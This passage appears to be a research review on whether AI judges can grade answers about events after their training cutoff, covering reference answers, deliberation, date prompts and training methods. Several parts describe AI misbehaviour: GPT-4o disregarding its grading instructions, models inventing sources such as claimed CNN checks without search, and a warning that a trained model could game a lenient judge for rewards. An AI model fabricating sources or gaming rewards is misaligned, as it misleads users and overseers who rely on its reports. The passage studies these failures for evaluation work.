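Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 answers that two people had also graded. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human grader, compared with 0.90 between the two humans. With only 50 answers, that difference could easily be chance.

In some of the disagreements, GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge, even though its prompt began "Do not fact-check or rely on world knowledge." One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes." The candidate answer agreed but, following a deliberately absurd source text, recommended polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Most people would want this answer to fail, but the grading rules allowed false details as long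 as the main answer was right.

The researchers warn that stronger models may make the problem worse. Their evidence comes from a test in which GPT-5.2 answered multiple-choice questions, not one in which it acted as a judge. They told it to use only a supplied passage, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible and contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. This supports the warning because grading against a reference also requires a model to set its own beliefs aside.

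Their other main piece of evidence points the opposite way. When they told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, a plausible passage that contradicted its beliefs cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. A judge that followed passages this readily would trust a plausible reference too much instead of overruling it.

GPT-5's results in *Judging Against the Reference* are better evidence on this question because GPT-5 was grading answers. It lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, even with random swaps, whereas GPT-4o lost at least 27. GPT-5.2 could be a worse judge than GPT-5, but neither study shows that it is.

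### What a reference answer can't do

A reference answer prevents errors from outdated knowledge only if it is current. FreshQA's annotators recheck its answers every week, according to *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), but many older benchmarks have never updated their answer keys.

Keeping the references current matters more when the judge follows them closely. GPT-5 accepted 98.5% of the answers that matched a false, randomly chosen reference on FreshQA, so it would presumably also accept an outdated answer that matched an outdated reference. A judge that sometimes overrules its references might catch a few of these mistakes, but only where its own knowledge is newer than the reference. An evaluator who keeps the references current should prefer a judge that follows them.

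Longer answers also contain claims that the reference doesn't cover. Suppose the reference for a question about a football coach is "C", and the candidate answer is "C, who replaced B in 2023 and won the league in 2025". A judge with a 2022 cutoff can confirm the name but not the league title. If it ignores everything except the name, it will accept the answer even if the claim about the title is false. If it checks the title against its stored knowledge, it is again judging closed-book and may reject a correct answer. GPT-4o's verdict on the toothache answer shows that a judge may check the extra claims even when its prompt forbids this.

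For some requests, no short reference could cover everything. One prompt in *BlindToChange* asks for a few veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. Tony Hoare would once have been an obvious choice, but he died on March 5, 2026. A reference can include an instruction to mark down any answer that suggests him, but it can't show whether the other people in an answer are still alive unless someone has already looked up everyone a model might name.

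## Whether longer deliberation can make up for a missing fact

Evaluators can often have a judge write more reasoning before its verdict, and longer *deliberation* of this kind does help models with mathematics and programming. But there is a simple argument that it can't help a closed-book judge with a fact from after its knowledge cutoff:

1. The right verdict depends on some fact F, such as who won an election.
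2. Neither the judge's weights nor its prompt contains information that settles F.
3. Closed-book deliberation only processes the weights and the prompt.
4. Therefore deliberation can't make the judge more accurate than the weights and the prompt already allow.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For real judges, they sometimes aren't.

### The data processing inequality

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give a formal version of the argument. It uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which holds that processing data can't add information about whatever the data describe. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Let c be the prompt, A the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the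 model writes, and R its final response. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c).

A model's final response can't contain more information about the correct answer than its reasoning does, and its reasoning can't contain more than the model does. This is because each new word depends only on the weights, the prompt, the words so far and chance. Once these are fixed, the correct answer has no further influence on the next word, however long the reasoning gets.

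Zhao and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers and the model has no information about which is correct, it will be wrong at least 1 − log 2 / log m of the time. For 1,000 possible answers, this minimum is 90%. For two, it is zero, so the bound is not useful for a judge that only chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", though that case is easy to work out directly.

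### An election after the cutoff

Suppose X and Y ran against each other in an election after the judge's cutoff, and the judge's training data favored neither. The judge sees the question "Who won?" and the candidate answer "X". For now, suppose the model being graded was guessing too.

After deliberating, the judge accepts the answer with some probability r. Nothing available to the judge depends on the result, so r is the same whether X won or lost. The judge's accuracy is

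0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r) = 0.5,

whether it writes ten words or ten thousand. Deliberation can change r, but this only trades one error for the other. At r = 0.2, the judge rejects 80% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. At r = 0.9, it rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 90% of wrong ones.

The candidate answer is itself evidence, because the model that wrote it may have newer training data or a search tool. If that model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts a share r of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, the judge's accuracy is 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r). This is 26% at r = 0.2 and 90% at r = 1. Deliberation could produce that gain without supplying the missing fact. The judge would only need to work out that having no record of a recent event is no evidence against it. This is consistent with the inequality, because the useful information was already in the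 prompt.

Even then, the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It accepts both at the same rate, r, so q₁ + q₀ − 1, the number of points a model's score rises for each extra point of true accuracy, is r + (1 − r) − 1 = 0. Every model would get the same expected score on these questions, however many it got right, so a judge can be 90% accurate about recent elections and still be useless for ranking models on them.

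### More samples and more judges

An evaluator could run the same judge many times and take the majority verdict. The inequality also covers this case, because T can include every run. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority of 15 answers instead of a single answer, most models' accuracy on closed-book questions improved little or not at all. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained about four points on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. All five models gave fewer wrong answers, but mostly because the majority answer was now "I don't know". For OpenAI's o3-mini, 80% of the errors avoided on SimpleQA were replaced by "I don't know".

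A majority vote among different models doesn't make up for a fact they all lack. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows if every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently. Judges that know nothing about a recent election and guess at random are right half the time, and so is a majority of nine of them. If the judges tend to reject unfamiliar answers, voting makes things worse. Nine independent judges that each accept a correct answer 40% of the time will accept it by majority only 27% of the time.

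Real judges aren't independent, either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of questions about what one statement implies about another. He estimated the number of independent votes as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking for chain-of-thought reasoning didn't remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly puts the value of ten open-weight judges at 3.5 independent ones.

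Neither study used recent facts. Judges with similar cutoffs probably share even more errors on such facts, because they lack the same information. A panel can help if one member has a later cutoff, but the others may outvote it. On two of Kohli's three sets, the best single judge beat the panel, once by 6.5 points. For recent facts, an evaluator should probably use the judge with the latest cutoff instead of taking a vote.

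### Facts that a judge can predict

Some facts about events after the cutoff can be found or predicted from a judge's training data. Data up to 2024, for example, includes the location of the 2026 Winter Olympics. If polls gave X a 90% chance of winning an election, a judge that assumes X won has a 90% chance of being right. Deliberation can help here because working out such odds may take some reasoning. A judge can also reject some answers without F, such as the rumor about Barron Trump's Senate run.

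Models are not much good at predicting less certain events. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest cutoff among the models. The models were right 64% to 69% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 60%. With 300 questions the margin of error is about five points, so the weakest models may have done no better than that. Prediction markets favor questions whose outcomes are in doubt, though, so a judge might be able to foresee more of the answers in a set of ordinary news questions.

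### Facts that are stored but not used

A judge may use an older fact even though it has the newer one stored, as some models did with Vietnam's reform. In that case, longer deliberation could help it recall the newer fact.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases where four small open-weight models could produce a new fact but still ranked the old one higher. They took 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, including new heads of government, chief executives and coaches. For each change, they compared the probabilities a model gave the old and new names, first for a plain question ("Who is the head coach of...?") and then for a dated one ("As of 2023, who was...?"). Among the changes for which a model could produce the new name, the old name was more probable without the date and the new name more probable with it in 4% to 10% of cases.

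In those cases, adding a short date to the start of the plain question led the models to give the new name 61% to 81% of the time. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact worked only 15% to 42% of the time. The date's success is partly due to selection, because Hossain and colleagues had chosen cases in which another dated question worked. Still, the models got no new information about who held the office, so the name must have been in their weights.

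The study didn't test deliberation. A judge might supply the cue itself by writing "as of 2024" in its reasoning, but it would first need some sign that it had a newer fact stored. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal states to find these cases, and it did little better than chance. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, no method reliably produced the newer name. This may matter less for a judge, which is already given one of the names.

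Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, found more direct signs that seeing the current answer helps models. They wrote questions based on announcements by the cloud services AWS and Azure and on World Health Organization reports of disease outbreaks. For each of 12 models, they counted only the latest answer published before that model's cutoff as correct. The models got 12% to 51% of open-ended questions right, but 53% to 76% of multiple-choice questions about the same facts. After giving an outdated answer to an open-ended question, models picked the current answer from a list 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the outbreak reports.

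Some of those picks were lucky guesses. If each list had four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time, which is not far below the figure for the outbreak reports.

Answering the yes/no questions is the task closest to closed-book judging. For each fact, a model had to confirm the current value in one question and reject a wrong value in another. Models got both right for 33% to 68% of the facts, depending on the model and the subject, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got both right for 43% of the AWS facts that had changed and 68% of those that hadn't. So a judge may recognize a current answer it wouldn't have produced itself, but not reliably.

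### How reasoning affects recall

Zhao and colleagues tested how much reasoning helps models answer factual questions from memory. They used 14 models and three question sets: SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (which resembles everyday search queries) and FRAMES (which requires combining several facts). They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against reference answers and disagreed with human graders on 2 of 300 answers.

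They first compared no thinking, or almost none, with a short period of thinking. These are the results for SimpleQA:

| Model | Right, without thinking | Right, with thinking | Wrong, without thinking | Wrong, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
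| Qwen3 8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

GPT-5 recalled more when it could think. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 45% without thinking to 74% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly answered more questions, and the share of their answers that were correct barely changed, from 30% to 32% for Gemini and from 38% to 36% for Claude. The Qwen models recalled no more with thinking and declined to answer more often, perhaps because they had few of these facts stored.

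Longer thinking added much less. On all three question sets, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at high effort as at low effort but was about equally accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but did not improve further at 2,048. The smallest budget had often cut them off mid-reasoning.

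Three papers from early 2026 make a stronger case for reasoning. One of them, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), found that models did 6.9 points worse on average when forced to skip their reasoning. Telling them to "think step-by-step" added just under a point to their normal performance. Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on held-out trivia rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its score on SimpleQA rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, since better recall helps little when a model has learned few of the facts.

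Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Thinking to Recall* why reasoning helps with questions that need no logical steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 26.2% with this filler, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The filler contains no facts, so the extra computation must have helped the model recall more of what was already stored in its weights. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

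The content of the reasoning also helped. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the kings in order. When the researchers removed the answer from that list and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off, it again answered correctly. Related facts seem to make a stored fact easier to retrieve.

Listing remembered facts before judging could backfire when a fact has changed. A judge that lists everything it remembers about a football team may write the former coach's name several times, which could make the new coach's name seem even less likely. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were wrong more often when the reasoning contained invented facts. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at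 least one was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates stored facts from missing ones. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when shown the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, didn't know roughly a quarter to a third of them.

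Among facts that models with built-in thinking had stored but didn't know, thinking recovered 40% to 65%. Among facts they hadn't stored, it recovered only 5% to 20%, and some of those may have been stored facts that the test missed. This is close to what the inequality predicts. But Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change over time, and none of these studies tested events from after the cutoff. The recovery rate for those events should be even lower, because the text reporting them hadn't been written by the cutoff.

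Judges may also gain less from deliberation than these figures suggest, because they already see a candidate answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to produce answers to the reversed questions but could pick those answers from a list about as well as other answers. Seeing a name in the prompt can therefore partly replace deliberation.

### Does longer reasoning make wrong answers more confident?

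In several models, longer reasoning made wrong answers more common, even when the models were told to answer only when sure. Between low and high effort, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. Of GPT-OSS-20B's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. The share of wrong answers fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, mostly because these models declined more questions.

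Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. The correct year is 1993. At low reasoning effort, the model considered several years and gave up. At high effort, it suggested 2005, then claimed in its reasoning to remember his name from a list of that year's fellows, and became "fairly sure".

With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash said it didn't know the amount of a bail bond from 2006. With 512, it described checking CNN and the New York Times and finding that both reported $2 million, although it had no search tool. The correct amount was $3,000. A judge that reasons this way could invent sources to justify marking a correct answer wrong, which would make its verdict look well researched.

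Such examples don't show how often this happens. In a broader measurement by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers first appear 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning is more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appears after about three times as many tokens. The figures still suggest that the model keeps writing long after it first mentions a wrong answer.

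Nel's figures don't show that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 badly overconfident about the prediction-market questions, as he claims. He asked each model for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", but GPT-5.2 evidently gave its confidence in its own answer, whether "yes" or "no". It gave at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time. Nel also compared different models rather than different amounts of reasoning by the same model.

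It is unclear how longer reasoning affects a judge that must reply "correct" or "incorrect". Such a judge already answers every question, so longer reasoning can't add errors by making it answer more of them. It could make the judge reject unfamiliar answers more firmly, or lead it to consider that its knowledge is out of date.

### What deliberation can still do

Deliberation can help a judge use information that is already in its prompt. *TIME* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about time, found that reasoning models were better than ordinary ones at working out the logic of dates in a text, though not consistently better at finding the dates. If a prompt states that C replaced B as coach in 2023, a judge may need to reason briefly before accepting "B" as the coach in 2021. Built-in thinking also made judges much better at following a reference answer that contradicted their own knowledge.

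Longer deliberation can also help a judge identify when it lacks a fact. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 20 of them about elections like the one above. It is right about 90% of the other 80 and half of the 20, so it makes 18 mistakes. If it could decline to grade and did so for exactly those 20, it would make eight mistakes. It would also lose ten verdicts that were right by luck, but the evaluator would know which answers to check by other means.

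A judge with a search tool can check facts itself, so the argument about closed-book deliberation doesn't apply to it. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that models often wrote plans for searches even though search was turned off. With search on, the same reasoning could have led to a real search and supplied the missing fact.

Longer deliberation can't supply a fact that is absent from both the weights and the prompt, but it can help a judge recall stored facts, compare supplied ones, and decide when to abstain. In the test proposed earlier, a closed-book judge grades a right and a wrong answer to each news question. An evaluator could check this claim by running that test with both short and long deliberation. Longer deliberation should sometimes help the judge tell the answers apart for events before its training cutoff, but hardly ever for unpredictable events after it.

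## Telling the judge the date and the limits of its knowledge

A closed-book judge can't reason its way to a fact it lacks, but an evaluator can add lines to its prompt that make the gap less harmful. Four kinds of line help with different errors:

| Line in the prompt | Error it can remove | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | Treating a past event as a future one, or assuming that an office-holder from years ago is still in office | The judge still doesn't know what happened |
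| The judge's own cutoff | Treating a missing record as evidence that an answer is wrong | The judge can't tell a right answer from an invented one |
| Permission to reply "cannot verify" | Forced guesses in either direction | The answer stays ungraded |
| Dated facts relevant to the question | False rejections and false acceptances that depend on those facts | Someone has to look up the facts first |

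Giving the judge both the current date and its training cutoff works best. A judge told that its training data end in 2022 and that it is now 2026 can infer that the football coach named in those data has probably left, but not who replaced him.

For a single question, a dated fact works much like a reference answer. But a list of dated facts can serve many questions and cover extra claims in a long answer. The dates help the judge with questions about the past. For example, "C replaced B in 2023" is more useful than "C is the coach" for a question about 2021.

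### A model prompt

A short judge prompt with all four lines could look like this (the wording is untested):

> You are grading an answer to a factual question.
>
> Today is December 5, 2026. Your knowledge is reliable only up to June 2024. You have little or no record of anything later, so an unfamiliar name or event from after that date is not evidence that the answer is wrong.
>
> Dated facts: On November 12, 2026, Google introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen.
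>
> If the dated facts, or facts that cannot have changed since June 2024, settle the question, reply "correct" or "incorrect". Otherwise reply "cannot verify".

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google gives its cutoff as January 2025, but LLMLagBench found the last sharp drop in the model's knowledge at June 2024. June 2024 is the safer date to give the judge, because a judge that relies on its training data for late 2024 would treat a fact missing from that data as evidence that an answer is wrong.

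Suppose the question is which Gemini model Google introduced on November 12, 2026, and the candidate answer is "Gemini 4 Hydrogen". Without any of these lines, the judge may assume that it is early 2025, place the announcement in the future and reply "incorrect". Adding only today's date puts the announcement in the past, but the judge still has no record of the model and may conclude that the name is invented.

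Telling the judge its training cutoff explains why it has no record of Hydrogen. But if it must answer "correct" or "incorrect", it has to guess, and it would make the same guess about "Gemini 4 Xenon", which doesn't exist. Letting it answer "cannot verify" prevents the false rejection but leaves the answer ungraded. The judge can accept Hydrogen and reject Xenon only if it is given the dated fact.

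Even then, the judge may occasionally overrule the dated fact, as judges in *Judging Against the Reference* did with reference answers.

### Does stating the date work?

*DEC-4B-022* (2026), a developer's log entry, describes a false rejection that giving the judges the date could plausibly fix. Three AI judges graded answers that cited American Community Survey data for 2020–2024, which had come out on January 29, 2026. The judges' knowledge ended with the 2019–2023 edition, so they scored the newer data as hallucinated. On the affected measure, the treatment group's answers scored 0.96, below the control group's 1.35. The developer then added the current date to the judges' prompt, followed by "Score based on data availability as of this date."

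One line may be enough in this case because the survey comes out every year. A judge whose training data includes the 2019–2023 edition can infer that the next one should exist by February 2026. It has no similar schedule for inferring the names of new Gemini models.

A log entry about one project is weak evidence, and no published study seems to have had the same judges grade the same answers with and without a stated date. Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they used a pair of dates for each outdated citation and so compared one date with another, not a date with no date.

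The evidence is better for models that answer questions. Phan and Nguyen tested how the wording and position of a date affect answers about Vietnam's reformed provinces. With reasoning off, all eight models gave only the old province less often when the question began with an "as of" date than when the system prompt gave today's date. The drop was 74 percentage points for GPT-6, but small enough to be chance for HY4. Moving the "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of the eight models. An "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three, and it made GPT-5.6-Terra 12 points worse.

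As in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the date only helped the models recall names they had already learned, so these results are weak evidence about how judges handle events after their cutoff. They do suggest that an evaluator should put the date next to the question, since a line in the system prompt may have little effect. Giving the models a tool that returns the date seems to work even worse. Five of six models without reasoning never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions but gave the old province every time.

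Giving a judge the wrong date can be worse than giving it none. When Phan and Nguyen set the system prompt's date to January 1, 2025, before the reform, every model gave only the old province for 80% to 100% of one group of wards. Claude Opus 5.5 had done so for 6% of those wards under a plain system prompt. The models were arguably right to follow the date, but an evaluator can supply an old date by accident. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the template that formats prompts for Llama 3.1 inserts July 26, 2024 unless the caller provides another date. Researchers often use Llama 3.1 as a judge, and some may have given it this date unintentionally.

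Other templates, including the one for GPT-OSS, insert the current date by default, so the judge's prompt changes from day to day. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested nine models on tasks including school mathematics, coding and translation, changing only the date in the system prompt. It argues that such hidden dates affect evaluations. An evaluator should therefore set the date explicitly and record it with the scores.

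If an evaluator in December grades answers that models gave in March, the judge's prompt should give the March date, because a question about the "current" coach means the coach in March. *TruthRL* (2025), which trains models to answer truthfully, handles this by including the time of each question in the prompt. Its prompt also lets the model answer "I don't know".

### What developers tell their models

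*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest example of a date instruction for a judge. The benchmark tests AI agents that handle phone calls about flights, staff benefits and computer problems. One of its judges, Claude Opus 4.6, checks whether the agent made anything up. The judge receives the conversation, the agent's instructions and a simulated current date. Under its prompt, a reference to this date is "grounded information, NOT hallucination", and so is anything the agent can calculate from it, such as when a voucher expires. The judge has to check the date field along with the other sources before flagging a statement.

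This prompt prevents the judge from marking an agent wrong for knowing the date. It works in EVA-Bench because the flights and account balances exist only in a simulated database, so the judge rarely needs knowledge of the outside world. The same prompt would be a poor choice for grading news because it tells the judge to flag facts that have no source in the conversation or instructions, and a correct answer about Gemini 4 Hydrogen would have no source in either.

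Anthropic's chatbot prompts come closer to what a closed-book judge needs. The November 9, 2026 version in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the current date and gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. Claude is meant to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from today. It "neither confirms nor denies" a user's claims about later events that it can't check without search. For questions about current office-holders, Claude gives the latest name it has, notes that the name may be outdated and suggests a web search. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same rule with a cutoff of June 2026, and adds that Claude should say when it can't verify a specific figure, name or fact.

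The Opus 5 prompt also covers a specific event. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both because of US export controls. It restored access on July 1. The prompt gives these dates, explains that the events fall after the model's cutoff, and tells Claude to confirm them and not to deny the suspension. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes the notice as a way to keep Claude from giving wrong answers about it. Presumably Anthropic thought "neither confirms nor denies" was inadequate for an event in its own history that many users would ask about.

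Anthropic publishes these prompts for its website and phone apps. An evaluator who calls the same model directly as a judge has to write the equivalent lines.

### Training a model to respect a date

Developers could also train a model to take dates into account. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for the opposite problem, in which a model uses information from after the date it was asked about. They call this *leakage*. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 1, 2015 may mention that Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

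The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. The effect of placement fits what Phan and Nguyen found. The effect of wording is a reason to state in a judge's prompt what the cutoff implies, instead of giving only a date.

Better prompts reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them. On questions about single events, Qwen2.5 7B leaked the later answer 76.8% of the time with a plain prompt, 56.0% with chain of thought, 29.5% when told to check its own answer, and 21.8% when given worked examples. GPT-5.4 leaked 49.6% of the answers when the cutoff fell one day before the event and 7.2% when it fell 30 days before.

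The training method, *temporal critique fine-tuning*, works as follows:

1. The researchers take a question, a cutoff date and a candidate response.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, writes a critique that explains whether anything in the response became known only after the cutoff, and ends with a verdict.
3. The smaller model learns to produce that critique and verdict from the same inputs.
4. At test time the smaller model simply answers questions, without writing a critique.

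Each question appears with three cutoffs, two wordings and two positions for the date, which makes twelve training examples. The same response can be acceptable under one cutoff and not under another, so the model has to learn how the response relates to the date.

After this training, Qwen2.5 7B leaked 0.75% of the single-event answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on good answers had only reduced the rate to 35.5%. When the model wrote longer, encyclopedia-style text, the share of leaked claims fell less, from 21.8% to 14.0%. The 0.75% may overstate how well the method works, because all the single-event questions are about events after the cutoff, and a model could score zero by refusing to answer any of them. The longer texts are better evidence that the model remained useful, since the accuracy of their claims rose from 61.7% to 66.2%.

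The training task is a form of judging, and it could help a judge with questions about the past, such as who coached the team in 2021. It wouldn't fix errors caused by outdated knowledge, because it teaches a model to set aside facts it has stored, and an outdated judge lacks the facts it needs. A developer could adapt the method by adding answers about events after the judge's cutoff and labeling them "cannot verify". Ding and colleagues' results make this seem worth trying, but a judge trained this way might learn to abstain too often.

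### Judging a claim by how it is written

A judge that lacks the facts might still be able to use the way a claim tries to persuade as evidence. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about eight events or topics, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023, reported having no reliable information about any of the eight.

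GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims, and the researchers collected 40 true ones of similar length from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o-mini then rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7, while playing the part of a US adult. There were 50 such personas, which the researchers drew from a pool based on real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. Every persona rated all 280 claims under five conditions:

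- no briefing;
- an accuracy prompt, which asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of the model's knowledge;
- a reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true;
- strategy knowledge, a description of 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority and fear, with how often they occur in misinformation and in what combinations;
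- a full briefing with both the strategy knowledge and the reminder.

The researchers derived the strategy knowledge from 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, the gap is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. AUC is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one, with ties counted as half. The Gemini columns cover only the 105 false claims for which that model reported no factual basis.

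| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, gap | GPT-4o-mini, AUC | Gemini, true claims | Gemini, false claims | Gemini, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.682 | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 0.666 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Reminder | 1.00 | 0.686 | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 |
| Strategy knowledge | 1.61 | 0.818 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 |
| Full briefing | 2.06 | 0.812 | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 |

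The full briefing raised GPT-4o-mini's average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered its average rating of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. It therefore widened the gap between the two rather than shifting all ratings up or down. Asking the model to consider accuracy did not widen the gap, as one would expect when it lacks the relevant facts.

With strategy knowledge alone, Gemini became worse at telling true claims from false ones. Its ratings of true claims fell while those of false claims stayed the same, apparently because it held persuasive language against claims that were true. Adding the reminder reversed this. The reminder did more than its name suggests, since it also told the model to reserve skepticism for claims that both used persuasion strategies and were implausible. An evaluator who lists warning signs for a judge, as in the "blind judge" prompt that treats specific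 details as a sign of fabrication, should probably add a similar caution. (Gemini's cutoff is later than most of the events, so it may have recognized some of the true claims.)

The experiment probably overstates how much this would help a judge. GPT-4o had information about the persuasion strategies when it wrote 192 of the 240 false claims, so the briefing described features that GPT-4o had been told to use. The other 48 claims would be a fairer test. The experiment also used only 40 true claims, and its 50 personas were all the same model with different instructions. When 749 real people rated claims from the same set, the full briefing widened their average gap by only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened more, by 0.42 points, for claims on unfamiliar topics.

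A judge that lacks the facts can partly rely on style instead, but only when false claims sound different from true ones. One of the true claims is that six members of a maintenance crew died in the Baltimore collapse. Changing "six" to "nine" would make it false without adding any appeal to fear or authority. Wrong answers on a factual benchmark also usually sound like the right ones, so a briefing on persuasion would do little to help a judge choose between Hydrogen and Xenon.

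### Accepting inventions or giving no verdict

The main objection to telling a judge about its cutoff is that it may start to accept any recent claim. To avoid this, the prompt above instructs the judge only not to count an unfamiliar name as evidence against an answer. An instruction like "Trust claims about recent events" would make such a name count in the answer's favor. But a judge that has to reply "correct" or "incorrect" may treat the two instructions alike.

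Suppose it grades 100 answers about events after its cutoff, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. General knowledge lets it refute five of the wrong ones, and it can't confirm or refute any of the others. (These numbers are invented.) Three policies give very different results:

| Policy | False rejections | False acceptances | "Cannot verify" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject whatever it can't confirm | 80 | 0 | 0 |
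| Accept whatever it can't refute | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Reply "cannot verify" to whatever it can't settle | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Accepting is much better than rejecting here because most of the answers are right, but rejecting would be better for a much weaker model. An evaluator therefore needs a rough idea of how good the graded model is before choosing between the two.

Accepting claims the judge can't verify is riskier when its verdicts serve as training rewards. The model being trained could learn to get rewards by giving any plausible name with a recent enough date, since the judge can't check it. In training, a "cannot verify" verdict should therefore earn no more than a neutral reward.

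Answering "cannot verify" avoids errors in both directions, but in the example it leaves 95% of the answers ungraded. The loss is smaller on a mixed benchmark. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 80 are about office-holders and 20 are about new events. The judge doesn't know that only about 25 of the offices have changed hands, so a cautious judge would abstain on all 100 questions. It would leave 10% of the benchmark ungraded to avoid errors on at most 45 questions.

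Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini state the basis for its judgments of 800 false claims about the eight events. The model's output listed no factual basis for 398 of them and general knowledge for 370. The share without a basis ranged from 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, a subject of older conspiracy theories, to more than half for events such as the Olympics. A judge that abstained whenever it had no basis would have left about half of these claims ungraded.

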